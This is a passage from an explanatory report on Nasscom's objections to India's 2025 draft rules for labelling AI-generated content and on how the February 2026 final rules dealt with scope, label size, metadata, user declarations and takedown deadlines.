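# Nasscom's objections to India's draft rules on labelling synthetically generated content

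## Nasscom and the draft rules of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft rules on labelling content that a computer has created or altered so that it looks real. The draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), would have amended the IT Rules, the 2021 rules for social networks, web hosts and other online services. Services that help people make such content would have had to add a label covering at least 10% of the picture or the first 10% of an audio clip. Large social media platforms would have had to ask uploaders whether their material was synthetic and then check the answers. Law School Policy Review (2025) described the draft as India's first attempt at a regulatory framework for this kind of content. Nasscom, the trade association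 of India's technology industry, was among the groups that asked MeitY to loosen the proposed rules.

### Whom Nasscom represents

Nasscom dates from 1988 and, according to its *About us* page, had 397 members in 1995–96. By February 2026 it had more than 3,500. Its press release *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) lists members including AI start-ups, multinationals, product companies, engineering firms and "global capability centres", the offices through which foreign companies run their own technology work from India. The release gives the industry's estimated revenue for the 2026 financial year as $315 billion, of which $246 billion (about 78%) comes from exports. IT services account for $149 billion, engineering and research for $63 billion, outsourced business processes for $59 billion, and software products and hardware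 for the rest.

Most of this is work for other businesses, so many Nasscom members have different interests in a labelling rule than a social network does. A social network's main business depends on what its users post, so the rule affects that business with every upload. A firm that processes insurance claims for a client abroad publishes nothing to the public, but it may use software that drafts letters or cleans up scanned documents, and it needs to know whether the rule covers that software. A cloud company rents out machines and often cannot remove a particular file that a customer stores on them. For a start-up that sells a voice generator, the label becomes part of the product. Some of the global technology companies do several of these things and also run social networks, so the two sets of interests overlap.

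Nasscom also set up the Data Security Council of India (DSCI). IAPP's *A Self-Regulatory Initiative in Data Security and Privacy Protection* (2007) described the original plan for a self-regulatory organisation that would set and enforce privacy standards in the outsourcing industry. DSCI's *About us* now describes it as a non-profit that speaks for the industry and does policy research, mainly on cyber security and data protection. Nasscom and DSCI filed joint feedback on an earlier draft of the intermediary rules in 2018, but DSCI sent MeitY its own comments on the October 2025 draft, so a DSCI position from that consultation is not evidence of Nasscom's.

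### Safe harbour, and how a platform loses it

The IT Rules apply to "intermediaries". Under the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of someone else. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* gives telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites as examples.

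Section 79 of the Act protects these companies from liability for what other people put on their systems, a protection known as safe harbour. UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*, a copy of the section in a United Nations legal database, sets out the conditions in full. The company must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or avoid starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or modifying its contents. Either way, it must also observe "due diligence" and follow the central government's guidelines. It loses the protection if it takes part in the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material quickly once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company has "actual knowledge" only when it receives a court order or a government notification.

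The IT Rules set out what due diligence requires. Under Rule 7, as reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 7 in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)*, an intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses the protection of section 79 and becomes liable to punishment under any law in force. The law firm Freshfields mentions fines under the IT Act and possible criminal liability.

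Suppose a fraudster uploads a video in which a cloned politician recommends a fake investment scheme. If the platform has safe harbour, the victims' claim is against the fraudster. If it has neglected its labelling duties, the victims can argue that it has lost safe harbour and is liable for the video. They would still have to prove that the platform broke the ordinary law, because losing safe harbour does not establish guilt. But a company that hosts billions of posts has good reason to avoid arguing such cases one by one, so a duty about the size of a label can matter a great deal to it.

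### What Nasscom had already argued in 2018

Nasscom had been through a similar consultation before. In December 2018, MeitY invited comments on draft intermediary rules aimed mainly at fake news and illegal content. The rules would have required intermediaries to respond faster to official requests, trace the person who first sent a message, and proactively monitor content. Nasscom welcomed the aim in its press statement but asked for narrower rules.

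Nasscom's main request concerned business-to-business services. In the feedback it filed with DSCI, it argued that most intermediaries do not help users share content publicly, citing outsourcing firms, accounting and payroll software, cloud infrastructure and online payment systems. It wrote that they should all keep safe harbour but could not sensibly all be held to the same due diligence. It said a cloud provider could not monitor and take down content as the draft demanded, and an outsourcing firm might break data protection law by making its clients' data traceable. Nasscom offered to help MeitY define the classes of intermediary and the duties for each.

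In its feedback, Nasscom also argued that rules made under section 79 can only set conditions for safe harbour, and that a provision that goes further exceeds the ministry's power and is invalid. It also asked for a clear definition of "knowingly host", a phrase in the existing rules whose meaning *Shreya Singhal* had left open.

In later meetings with MeitY, Nasscom made its first request more specific. It proposed a separate category of "computer resource service", with limited duties, for companies that only rent out processing or storage, because they cannot remove specific customer content. It wanted the heavier requirement to appoint a contact officer in India to apply to social media intermediaries with more than five million registered users. It also asked MeitY to encourage proactive monitoring without making it compulsory, since automated tools make mistakes.

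MeitY did adopt such a threshold. Under the 2021 rules, a social media platform with five million registered users in India is a "significant social media intermediary" (SSMI) and has extra duties. Nasscom had suggested the same number, though this does not prove that MeitY took it from Nasscom. Rule 3 still applied to all intermediaries, however, and MeitY's October 2025 draft placed one of its two new labelling duties in that rule.

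### Why MeitY wanted labels

The ministry's explanatory note to the draft begins with deepfakes, meaning fabricated or manipulated audio and video of real people. Telangana Today quotes its warning about "convincing falsehoods" that people can use to spread misinformation, ruin reputations, influence elections or commit financial fraud. The note also lists impersonation, and Mondaq's *Drafting Deepfake Defences* cites its examples of videos that impersonate public figures and synthetic voices used in fraud. MeitY said it had prepared the draft after public discussions and parliamentary deliberations, according to Daily Excelsior's *Govt Proposes Tweaks In IT Rules; Moots Labelling, Markers For AI-Generated Content*. A 2024 advisory had already directed intermediaries to label synthetic output.

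Recent events gave the concern some basis. Onmanorama, drawing on Reuters, reported that deepfakes had alarmed officials during elections, and that the actors Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan were asking a Delhi judge to remove AI videos of them and prohibit new ones. India has nearly a billion internet users, and false stories there can set off violence between communities.

### The definition

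A new Rule 2(1)(wa) would have defined "synthetically generated information" (SGI) as information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition did not require harm or intent to deceive.

The second test, whether content appears authentic, would probably exclude an obvious cartoon or a clear parody. But it does little to exclude an honest photograph with corrected colours, which appears authentic because it is. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Proposes New Media Labelling obligations under Intermediary Rules* (2025), said the definition might cover photo enhancement, automated translation and AI-processed medical images. Another firm, Nishith Desai Associates, added text that a user had merely run through autocorrect. MeitY was very unlikely to pursue anyone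 over autocorrect, but a company deciding what to build has to go by the text, which covered far more than the frauds and fake election videos mentioned in the explanatory note.

### Unlawful content and removal

Rule 2(1A) would have had a smaller effect. It would have made "information" include SGI wherever the IT Rules refer to information used to commit an unlawful act. A platform would have had to treat a defamatory deepfake like any other defamatory post, including when a court or the government orders its removal. Much of this was arguably already the case, and Nishith Desai Associates read the clause as a clarification.

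Section 79 protects an intermediary on condition that it does not select or modify what it transmits, and a platform that deletes posts on its own initiative might seem to break this condition. The draft would have settled the doubt in platforms' favour by adding a proviso to Rule 3(1)(b), which said that removing material in the categories the rule prohibits would not break the conditions of safe harbour. The proviso covered all such material, synthetic or not, whether the platform removed it through its own "reasonable efforts" or after a user's complaint. AZB & Partners called this protection for good-faith removal, although the clause does not contain the words "good faith", and objected that it gave platforms wide discretion without procedural safeguards for the people whose posts are removed.

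### Services that make synthetic content

The 10% figure comes from Rule 3(3), which covered any intermediary offering a computer resource that "may enable, permit, or facilitate" the making or altering of SGI. The intermediary would have had to ensure that every item carried a prominent label or an embedded "permanent unique metadata or identifier" that immediately showed the item was synthetic and made with its service.

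The draft rules required any label, metadata or identifier a service used to be visible or audible. It had to cover at least 10% of the surface of the display or, for audio, play during the first 10% of the duration. Invisible provenance metadata, which records in the file where it came from and how someone changed it, would not have been enough by itself, although the first part of the requirement seems to offer a choice between a visible label and machine-readable data inside the file.

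For video, the draft required the label to cover a tenth of the frame but did not say how long it had to stay on screen. In a standard high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a tenth is a band 108 pixels high across the full width. Nishith Desai Associates calculated that in a ten-minute recording, the notice would run through the whole first minute. The firm found no stated reason for choosing 10%. Dhruv Garg of the Indian Governance and Policy Project, a research firm, told reporters that the figure was among the first attempts anywhere to set a numerical standard for visibility. The final rules dropped the percentage and required "prominent visibility", in the wording that ThePrint quotes.

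The second half of Rule 3(3) prohibited the service that made an item from enabling anyone to modify, suppress or remove the label. It placed no duty on a user who later cropped the picture in another program.

MeitY said it aimed to label "all public-facing AI-generated media", but Rule 3(3) was not limited to public content. As worded, it required the same band across the picture for an internal training video or a mock-up for a client. The rule might also have covered cloud companies, because a customer can run an image generator on rented machines, which then "facilitate" the result. Nasscom had raised a similar problem seven years earlier, when it asked for separate treatment of companies that supply only computing power.

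Some also doubted that the rule covered the companies it seemed to be aimed at. The digital rights group SFLC.in argued that a generative AI service is not an intermediary, because it produces content itself in response to a prompt, and that Parliament would have to amend the IT Act to cover such services. AZB & Partners thought most developers of foundational AI systems were unlikely to qualify as intermediaries, citing a 2023 Delhi High Court decision under which a company's status depends on how active a role it plays. If they are right, the usual sanction, loss of safe harbour, is also weak, because safe harbour only protects a company from liability for other people's content, not for its own output.

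### Platforms that display it

Rule 4(1A) would have applied to SSMIs, wherever the content came from. Before publishing a user's content, the platform would have had to ask the user to declare whether it was SGI, then check the declaration using "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" that took account of the content's nature, format and source. If either the declaration or the check showed that the content was synthetic, the platform would have had to display it with a clear label.

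This rule sets no percentage. The draft applies the 10% minimum to the service used to make or alter the content, although *MeitY extends deadline for stakeholder comments on draft AI, deepfake content rules* (Nagar, 2025) applied it to Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and X. If a user made a voice clip in a cloning app and posted it on a large network, the app would have had to include an audible notice over the first tenth of the clip. The network would have had to ask the user about the clip, check the answer and add a label of its own design. A network with a built-in AI image tool would have had both sets of duties for pictures that its users made with the tool.

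The draft was unclear about how well the check had to work. The main clause required reasonable measures, which suggests that a platform doing its best would comply even if it missed some fakes. An explanation at the end of the rule extended the platform's responsibility to ensuring that no SGI appeared without a declaration or label. One can read that as the purpose of the reasonable measures or as a separate duty to achieve that result. A platform using an imperfect detector would comply under the first reading but breach the rule under the second.

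Another proviso treated a platform as having failed in due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI that broke the rules. Nishith Desai Associates asked whether a platform "knows" as soon as one user flags a post as AI-made, or only after it has investigated. Nasscom had asked much the same question about "knowingly host" in 2018. Nishith Desai Associates also noted that the draft set no penalty for users who declare falsely, which left the risk with the platform.

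### The consultation

MeitY asked for rule-by-rule comments and first gave the public fifteen days, until 6 November 2025, to submit them. Stakeholders wanted more time, and on 6 November Nagar reported that the ministry had extended the deadline to 13 November, for a total of 22 days. On the last day, Business Standard (2025) reported the objections of the Internet and Mobile Association of India, a separate industry body. BABL AI's *India’s Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules on AI-Generated Content* (2025), relaying an Economic Times report, placed Nasscom among the groups pressing for a more flexible approach.

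## What Nasscom asked MeitY to change

Nasscom's objections to the draft first became public in Mint on 8 November 2025, two days after MeitY extended the deadline. Das (2025), in *Move to label all AI on social media faces pushback*, wrote that Nasscom, large technology companies and policy think tanks considered the proposals expensive and impractical, and wanted the rules to focus on preventing harm from AI. Nasscom had not yet sent MeitY its official response, according to Mint's *Move to tag social media AI content runs into resistance* (2025). Its requests appeared a few days later in the Economic Times report that BABL AI summarised on 13 November.

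The following account of Nasscom's position is based on press reports, not on its submission. The reports are fairly clear about the scope of the rules and the fixed-size label, but they attribute nothing specific to Nasscom on metadata or user declarations. DSCI covered both in a published summary of its own comments, but Nasscom may have argued something different or not addressed them.

### Which content the rules should cover

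Nasscom wanted the rules to target harmful or misleading synthetic media instead of everything an algorithm has altered. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents large global software companies, asked for the same thing, according to BABL AI. The draft covered items based on how they were made and whether they looked real, while Nasscom's test would have depended on an item's effect on the people who see it.

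If a wedding photographer used software to remove a yellow cast from a picture, the draft's wording would cover the result and require the editing program to put a label across a tenth of it. Under Nasscom's approach, the picture would need no label because the correction misleads nobody about the wedding.

The definition could also catch an email that an office worker asks a writing assistant to polish. DSCI gave "routine text refinement" as an example of harmless output that could be caught. It is also unclear what a label on an email would look like, since the draft sets a minimum size only for labels on visual displays and in audio. Nasscom's approach would not cover the email unless, for example, the sender was using the assistant to impersonate the recipient's bank.

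A fabricated video in which a politician announces that an election has been postponed would fall under either test. DSCI would place it in the highest of several risk tiers, along with financial fraud, sexual images made or shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material. For this tier, DSCI accepted visible and persistent disclosure, provenance data embedded in the file, priority flagging, and detection tools whose accuracy outsiders can audit. The industry and MeitY thus held similar positions on the kind of video that prompted the draft. Satire that people might take for fact and synthetic product endorsements would face lighter requirements, such as a label explaining the context. The press reports do not say whether Nasscom also proposed tiers.

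Someone has to apply a harm test, often before any harm has happened. The company behind a video generator knows that its software made the politician's video, but it has to decide whether to label the file when the software produces it, without knowing whether the customer will use it in a comedy show or send it to voters on the eve of a poll. DSCI objected that the draft's phrase "reasonably appears to be authentic" was subjective, but deciding whether something is misleading takes at least as much judgment. A harm test suits a platform handling a complaint about a particular post much better than it suits a toolmaker. A list of exempt edits would be easier for toolmakers to follow.

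In December 2025, MeitY's most senior civil servant, its secretary S Krishnan, said that excluding every kind of modification could be a problem. He gave the example, reported by Business Standard, of someone using AI to change two or three words in a real conversation. Removing "not" from "I will not resign" barely changes the file but reverses its meaning. This is a good argument against exempting edits just because they are small. It is a weaker argument against Nasscom's request, because the altered recording misleads listeners and a harm-based rule would still cover it.

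Companies that would have to pay for the labels stood to benefit from a narrower definition. However, WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses, also told MeitY that the definition was too broad.

### The 10% label

Nasscom questioned whether the labelling requirements were technically feasible and said that uniform rules could burden start-ups and small businesses disproportionately. It asked for a flexible approach in line with rules elsewhere. BABL AI's summary does not give a label size or format that Nasscom would have accepted. DSCI asked for labels suited to each format and phased in according to risk, and warned that a fixed size or a compulsory audio notice would disrupt users' experience.

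The effect of the 10% minimum depends a good deal on the format. A vertical phone video is commonly 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. A label covering a tenth of it could be a band across the full width, 192 pixels high. At the bottom of the screen, the band would share space with the caption and account name that many apps put there. A square label would measure about 455 pixels on each side, more than two-fifths of the picture's width.

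If the notice had to fill the whole first tenth of an audio recording, a one-minute clip would need six seconds of notice and a two-hour podcast would need twelve minutes. An eight-word notice takes a little over three seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute, so the podcaster would have to repeat it more than 200 times or play some other signal underneath the conversation. A fifteen-second clip would have only one and a half seconds for the notice, enough for three or four words. The draft could also be read as requiring only one short notice somewhere in the first tenth, and a ministry that wanted the rule to work would probably have settled on that reading.

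The size of the label also did not depend on how much of the item was synthetic. A podcast in which software had replaced one mispronounced name would need the same notice as one voiced entirely by software.

These examples support Nasscom's complaint about a single rule for every format. Its point about start-ups is less straightforward, because drawing a band across a picture takes very little code, and a small company without lawyers may find a fixed number easier to follow than a duty to choose something "appropriate". The larger cost is probably commercial. A shop that wants product pictures will avoid an image generator that covers a tenth of each picture, and a start-up with a single product cannot make up the loss elsewhere. A start-up that sells abroad would also have to maintain a separate version for India or give foreign customers a label that their law does not require.

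MeitY replied that a label restricts nothing. The day after the draft came out, Krishnan said the government was asking creators only to label AI content so that audiences could make informed choices, as Metro Vaartha's *Govt not asking creators to restrict AI content, only to label it* reported. At a Nasscom event later in the year, he said a label lets people examine what they are looking at, according to Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation*. This is a reasonable case for a label, but it does not explain why the label should cover a tenth of the picture. A minimum size does stop companies from hiding the notice in a corner in pale grey type. A rule that the notice be easy to read could do that too, though it would leave more room for argument about whether a company had complied.

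### How viewers respond to labels

DSCI also argued that visible labels may do little to curb misinformation and may create confusion or misplaced trust. It cited "studies" without naming any. Published experiments partly support its claim.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, ran two survey experiments with 7,579 participants in the United States. They showed participants social media posts and compared process labels, which identified the content as made by AI, with harm labels, which warned that it could mislead. Every label tested reduced belief in the posts' claims. But labels that only mentioned AI, like the one the draft required, had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post.

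*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some first read a warning that the video was fake, but most of them still relied on the video when judging whether the person was guilty, including people who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that the way they framed the task may account for some of this.

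The two results are compatible, because a label can make people somewhat less likely to believe a video and still leave many of them under its influence. That effect is weaker than MeitY might hope for, but it shows that labels do something. Neither study tested a label that covers a tenth of the screen, so they offer no direct evidence for or against the 10% figure. Labels could also hurt honest users. If an accurate public health video carries an AI label because a machine translated the narration, some viewers may trust it less.

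The finding on engagement is also relevant to criticism from IT for Change (2025), an Indian non-profit that works on digital policy and wanted stricter rules than Nasscom did. It told MeitY that labels and user declarations were inadequate against the viral spread of synthetic content. A labelled video can still spread quickly because people may share it without believing it, if they find it funny or useful to their side. IT for Change recommended further due diligence duties for large platforms and argued that the IT Rules could not replace a comprehensive framework for governing AI. It also asked MeitY to deny safe harbour to services that generate content. Both organisations wanted more attention to harm, but Nasscom wanted to reduce the number of companies and items under the rules, while IT for Change wanted platforms to do more.

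### Metadata

According to press reports, Nasscom made a general request for harmonised rules, while BSA recommended a specific technology. BSA told MeitY that people could easily remove visible watermarks and labels, and that such marks could make Indian content less competitive abroad. BABL AI reports that BSA instead recommended machine-readable markers that follow international standards, such as the one from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

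A program that follows the C2PA standard attaches a record to a file, listing the tool that made the file and any later changes. It adds a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record cryptographically. Another program can then check that the signature is valid and that the content still matches the fingerprint, which it will not if someone has altered the content without updating the record. The record cannot establish that the scene in a picture took place, and the absence of a record proves very little, because many cameras and editing programs do not create one.

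This would help platforms more than viewers, who see a notice only if the app reads the record and displays one. Metadata and visible labels therefore work best together. The tool writes the record, and the platform uses it to decide which posts need a label, provided the record is still attached when the file arrives. The wedding photographer could deliver a picture without a visible label, and a social network could still find out which software had edited it.

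DSCI similarly asked MeitY to promote machine-readable metadata and encourage companies to adopt industry standards voluntarily. Although it described detection, watermarking and provenance tools as immature, unable to work with one another and easy to bypass, it proposed embedded provenance and auditable detection for its highest tier, the most dangerous content. If the tools are as poor as DSCI said, they will fail most often in that tier, because people who make fraudulent videos have the strongest reasons to remove the provenance data.

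Some platforms also had doubts about metadata. An executive close to Meta, who spoke to Das anonymously, said that people can tamper with both watermarks and metadata, and called tagging every item "a massive commercial exercise". A company of Meta's size would still bear the cost of handling every upload if metadata replaced the visible label.

### Declarations and checks

The draft's other main requirement was that large platforms ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. In 2018, Nasscom had opposed compulsory proactive monitoring because automated tools make mistakes. Its 2025 concern about technical feasibility may well have extended to these checks, but there is no mention of this in the press reports.

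DSCI did address the duties to verify declarations and keep unlabelled synthetic content from appearing. It argued that these in effect require platforms to screen posts before publication. It said this might conflict with safe harbour and with the *Shreya Singhal* judgment, which tied "actual knowledge" to a court order or government notification. It also objected that the draft set no standard for "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", so a platform could not tell in advance whether its detector was good enough.

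The argument from *Shreya Singhal* is open to question. The Supreme Court was considering the removal of unlawful material, and it did not want private companies to decide which of millions of complaints were legally sound. Whether a computer generated a video is a factual question, and if it did, the platform has to label the post, not delete it. Section 79 also makes due diligence a separate condition of safe harbour, which gives the government some room to add duties. DSCI's case is stronger against the proviso on platforms that "knowingly permitted" unlabelled content. Under that clause, a platform could fail in its due diligence, and so risk its safe harbour, without any court order.

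The practical objection is easier to support. As an illustration, a platform might receive 10 million uploads a day, 5% of them synthetic, and use a detector that catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 2% of authentic ones. Each day the detector would correctly flag 450,000 items, miss 50,000 and wrongly flag 190,000, so about three in ten of its flags would be wrong. A platform worried about losing its safe harbour would probably make the detector more sensitive, which would catch more fakes but also mislabel more real photographs and recordings. Executives who spoke to the Economic Times also expected more moderation errors, and WITNESS considered automated verification unworkable.

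A declaration without a check would avoid these errors, but it would depend on uploaders being honest, and a fraudster would not declare a fake. DSCI preferred to keep the existing notice-and-action system, in which a platform responds after someone reports a post. It also asked MeitY to work out technical standards with the large platforms and to avoid making them act like courts. Notice and action would spare platforms from inspecting every upload, but it would leave a convincing fake unlabelled until somebody noticed it, and IT for Change's point about viral spread matters most in those first hours.

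### How BSA and IAMAI differed from Nasscom

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), replying on behalf of social media companies and other intermediaries, was the most hostile of the three associations. It called the draft "unimplementable" and warned of large-scale disruption to India's digital economy (Aryan, *AI content norms unimplementable*). Like Nasscom, it objected to the scope, saying that the definition would cover routine editing in journalism, advertising, education and research. But it also argued that MeitY needed no new labelling rule, because the IT Act, the 2021 rules and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, already covered every aspect of the problem. Nasscom's reported requests left room for a rule about harmful or misleading media. So did those of BSA (2025), which welcomed MeitY's initiative and acknowledged the growing misuse of synthetic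 content before arguing for machine-readable marking. BSA was more specific about scope in March 2026, after the final rules had come into force, when it asked MeitY to concentrate provenance duties on consumer-facing pictures, audio and video and to leave out AI-generated text. That would exempt the office worker's polished email, along with much of the software that Nasscom's members run for other businesses.

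## How the final rules of February 2026 compare with Nasscom's requests

On 20 January 2026, three weeks before MeitY issued the final rules, Krishnan told a Nasscom event that they were going through legal vetting. Outlook Business reported him as saying that the rules would impose obligations on providers of AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and on social media platforms. He said both were large technology firms that knew how to label content. His description did not mention the start-ups and small businesses that Nasscom had said uniform rules could burden most.

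A month earlier, Krishnan had told the news agency PTI that the industry was "fairly responsible" and had not seriously pushed back against labelling (Business Standard, *Labelling AI content over, rules to follow soon*, 2025). He said companies mainly wanted clarity about how much modification would count. Phones, for example, improve pictures as they take them, and companies did not want the rules to cover enhancements that leave the facts unchanged. Krishnan considered this request reasonable and said the government could "certainly accommodate" it.

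This was a fair description of Nasscom and BSA, but not of IAMAI, which had opposed any new labelling rule.

### The four disputed issues

MeitY published the 2026 Amendment Rules in the official gazette on 10 February. The table compares them with the October draft and with Nasscom's requests as reported in the press.

| Issue | October 2025 draft | Final rules | Nasscom's reported request |
|---|---|---|---|
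| Definition | Any information that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true" | Realistic audio, pictures and video of people or events, with three exclusions | Target harmful or misleading media: partly met |
| Label | At least 10% of the display, or the first 10% of the audio | A prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start; no minimum size | Flexible labelling: met |
| Metadata | A label or an embedded identifier, visible or audible in either case | A label and also embedded metadata, "to the extent technically feasible" | Rules in line with those elsewhere: partly met |
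| Declarations | Large platforms ask users and check the answers | The same duties | No specific request reported |

The final definition, which MeitY reproduces on a government information portal, leaves out text, so the office worker's polished email is outside the rules. It also requires an item to depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable" from the real thing. An AI-generated picture of a chair for a shop's catalogue therefore seems to be outside the rules too, because it shows neither a person nor an event. A picture of a realistic model sitting in the chair would probably need a label.

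The law firm JSA's memo *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) describes the three exclusions. The first covers routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction and noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning of the original. The second covers documents, training materials, research and illustrative content prepared in good faith, unless the result is a false document. The third covers software that only improves accessibility, translation, searchability or the like, without generating or manipulating any material part of the content.

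The editing exclusion depends on whether an edit changes the content's meaning, so even a small edit can fall outside it. The wedding photographer can correct the yellow cast without adding a label, but someone who uses AI to cut "not" from a politician's sentence cannot claim the exclusion. This addresses Krishnan's concern about small edits and the companies' concern about phone cameras.

Some cases remain unclear. An unofficial copy of the ministry's FAQ, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, lists a realistic AI reconstruction of an event as SGI but excludes educational material with illustrative content. A school film with a realistic AI reconstruction of a battle fits both descriptions. The FAQ is not legally binding, so it could not settle a dispute about the film.

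The final rules only partly met Nasscom's request on scope because realistic synthetic content needs a label even when it is harmless. For example, an accurate weather forecast read by a lifelike virtual presenter would still need a label.

The final rules do use a harm test, but they use it to prohibit four kinds of synthetic content: sexual or privacy-invading material, including child abuse material; false documents and electronic records; material relating to explosives or weapons; and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. Services must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making or sharing SGI that breaks the law. A company with a video generator therefore has to judge in advance whether a clip of a politician's cloned speech would deceive people. Nasscom's harm test would have created the same difficulty. It is unclear whether a prominent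 label would exempt such a clip from the prohibition.

The final rules also cover more services than the draft did. The draft's Rule 3(3) applied to services that help people create or alter synthetic content. The final version adds services that help people disseminate it, according to JSA and to *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), by the human rights organisation WITNESS. A discussion forum with 50,000 members could therefore have labelling duties without offering any AI tool, although it would not have to collect user declarations. MeitY moved away from what Nasscom wanted for small companies here, as Rule 3(3) has no exemption for start-ups.

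The final rules require a visual label to be easy to notice and an audio notice to come at the start. A two-hour podcast that might have needed twelve minutes of notice under the draft can now open with a one-sentence notice. But a listener who joins halfway through will miss it, and anyone who shares an excerpt can leave it out. The rules also do not say how long a label must stay on screen in a video. MeitY later proposed continuous labels to close this gap.

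Nasscom got the flexibility it asked for, but a company that uses a small label in one corner now has to defend it as "prominent". BSA still objected to compulsory visible marks of any size.

Under the draft, a service could have complied with a visible label alone. The final rules require both a label and data embedded in the file. Rule 3(3)(a)(ii), as quoted by WITNESS, requires "permanent metadata or other appropriate technical provenance mechanisms" with a unique identifier, but only "to the extent technically feasible". This qualifier is new, and it applies to the embedded data but not to the visible label.

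The phrase "other appropriate technical provenance mechanisms" probably allows the C2PA standard, as long as the record includes the required identifier. But MeitY did not name C2PA or require services to be able to read one another's records. Companies that already use an international standard may be able to keep it, but they cannot count on other services in India to recognise it.

The final rules still require large platforms to ask users to declare whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers before publication and label any uploads that are synthetic. The rules also keep the clause on platforms that "knowingly" permit violations. MeitY thus rejected DSCI's preference for notice and action, and the request by WITNESS (2025) to withdraw automated verification.

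MeitY's example of compliance is to ask a yes-or-no question about AI, then check the answer using metadata or "detection signals". In its assessment of the final rules, WITNESS argued that current detectors give inconsistent results across file types and contexts, and noted that users have no process for challenging a wrong decision. A photographer whose authentic protest picture is labelled as AI could lose the audience's trust while the picture is still newsworthy.

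### Whether Nasscom influenced the changes

JSA comes closest to crediting Nasscom. It names the association among the industry bodies that raised concerns about breadth, feasibility and innovation, and concludes that MeitY "likely considered" some of their representations. JSA infers this from the changes, and many others had asked for similar changes. WITNESS counts the audio-visual scope, the exclusion of routine edits and the removal of the 10% minimum among its own partly adopted recommendations. DeepStrat's *India's Draft SGI Rules* describes further objections from the Internet Freedom Foundation, the AI Knowledge Consortium and DeepStrat itself.

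Krishnan's December interview is better evidence, at least for the editing exclusion. He called the industry's request for it reasonable and said the government could accommodate it, and the final rules then included it. But he was speaking about the industry as a whole. No comparable evidence links Nasscom, or any other single group, to the removal of the 10% minimum.

There is no known Nasscom statement on the final rules. DSCI published a short notice, *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), two days after the rules came out, which describes them without taking a position. It also published a separate analysis under its own name.

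### What the consultation draft had not contained

The final rules shortened several deadlines that the October draft had left alone. The new limits apply to all kinds of content, not only SGI:

| What the service must do | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on complaints about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
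| Act on certain other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

MeitY explains that a service that receives a notice at 11 a.m. has until 2 p.m. to comply. For a small company, the shorter deadline may matter more than the size of a label. Under the old limit, staff could deal with a Tuesday evening order when they came in on Wednesday. Now someone has to be available at all times, even if no order ever arrives. That takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, or at least five people working five shifts each.

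The two-hour limit raises a different difficulty because it runs from a user's complaint. When a user complains that a video is an impersonation, the platform has two hours to decide whether the complaint is right, without the judge's decision that a court order would provide. Removing the video is usually the safer choice, because the final rules protect a platform's safe harbour when it removes content in compliance with them.

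MeitY justified the amendments as a whole by pointing to advances in AI and to fraud, sexual images made without consent, child abuse material and misinformation that threatens public order. These are good reasons for speed in some cases. WITNESS, which opposed much of the final package, accepted that intimate images and child abuse material should be removed quickly because each further view adds to the harm. But the ministry's reasons do not explain why an order about an allegedly defamatory article should have the same three-hour limit. *From draft to notification* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, argues that the rules keep the form of notice and takedown but change how it works in practice. A company with three hours has little chance to get legal advice on an order that seems too broad, let alone challenge it in court.

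Other additions received less attention. Services must remind users of the rules every three months instead of once a year. The final rules also added a duty to block unlawful SGI and a provision for disclosing an offending user's identity to a complainant who is a victim or acts for one. Applicable law limits such disclosures, but WITNESS objected that the user gets no warning or chance to contest them. Large platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use technical measures against certain unlawful content and must now use them.

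Companies had ten days to prepare before the rules took effect on 20 February. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group based in Washington, said in *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026) that this left little opportunity for technical work or meaningful consultation. It asked India to pause the rules and reopen the consultation.

CCIA was right that the public had no chance to comment on the shorter deadlines or the blocking duty. It overstated its case by including labelling among the new obligations, since the October draft had already proposed labels, declarations and verification. Its warning that there is no standard technique for identifying AI-generated text is also barely relevant to labelling rules that cover only audio and visual content. CCIA's other criticisms are closer to Nasscom's. It objected to uniform duties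 for infrastructure providers, model developers and consumer platforms, and said that companies further from the user often cannot see or control what the user makes. Nasscom had said much the same about cloud providers in 2018. CCIA also warned that the rules would affect American suppliers disproportionately.

MeitY issued a correction on 26 February, after the rules had taken effect. Its *Corrigenda* (2026) fixed two references to criminal law but did not change the deadlines or labelling duties.

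### Whether the metadata duty can work

Metadata can help a platform only if the tool writes a record, the record survives the upload, and the platform can read it and tell whether anyone has changed it. The final rules leave problems at each step.

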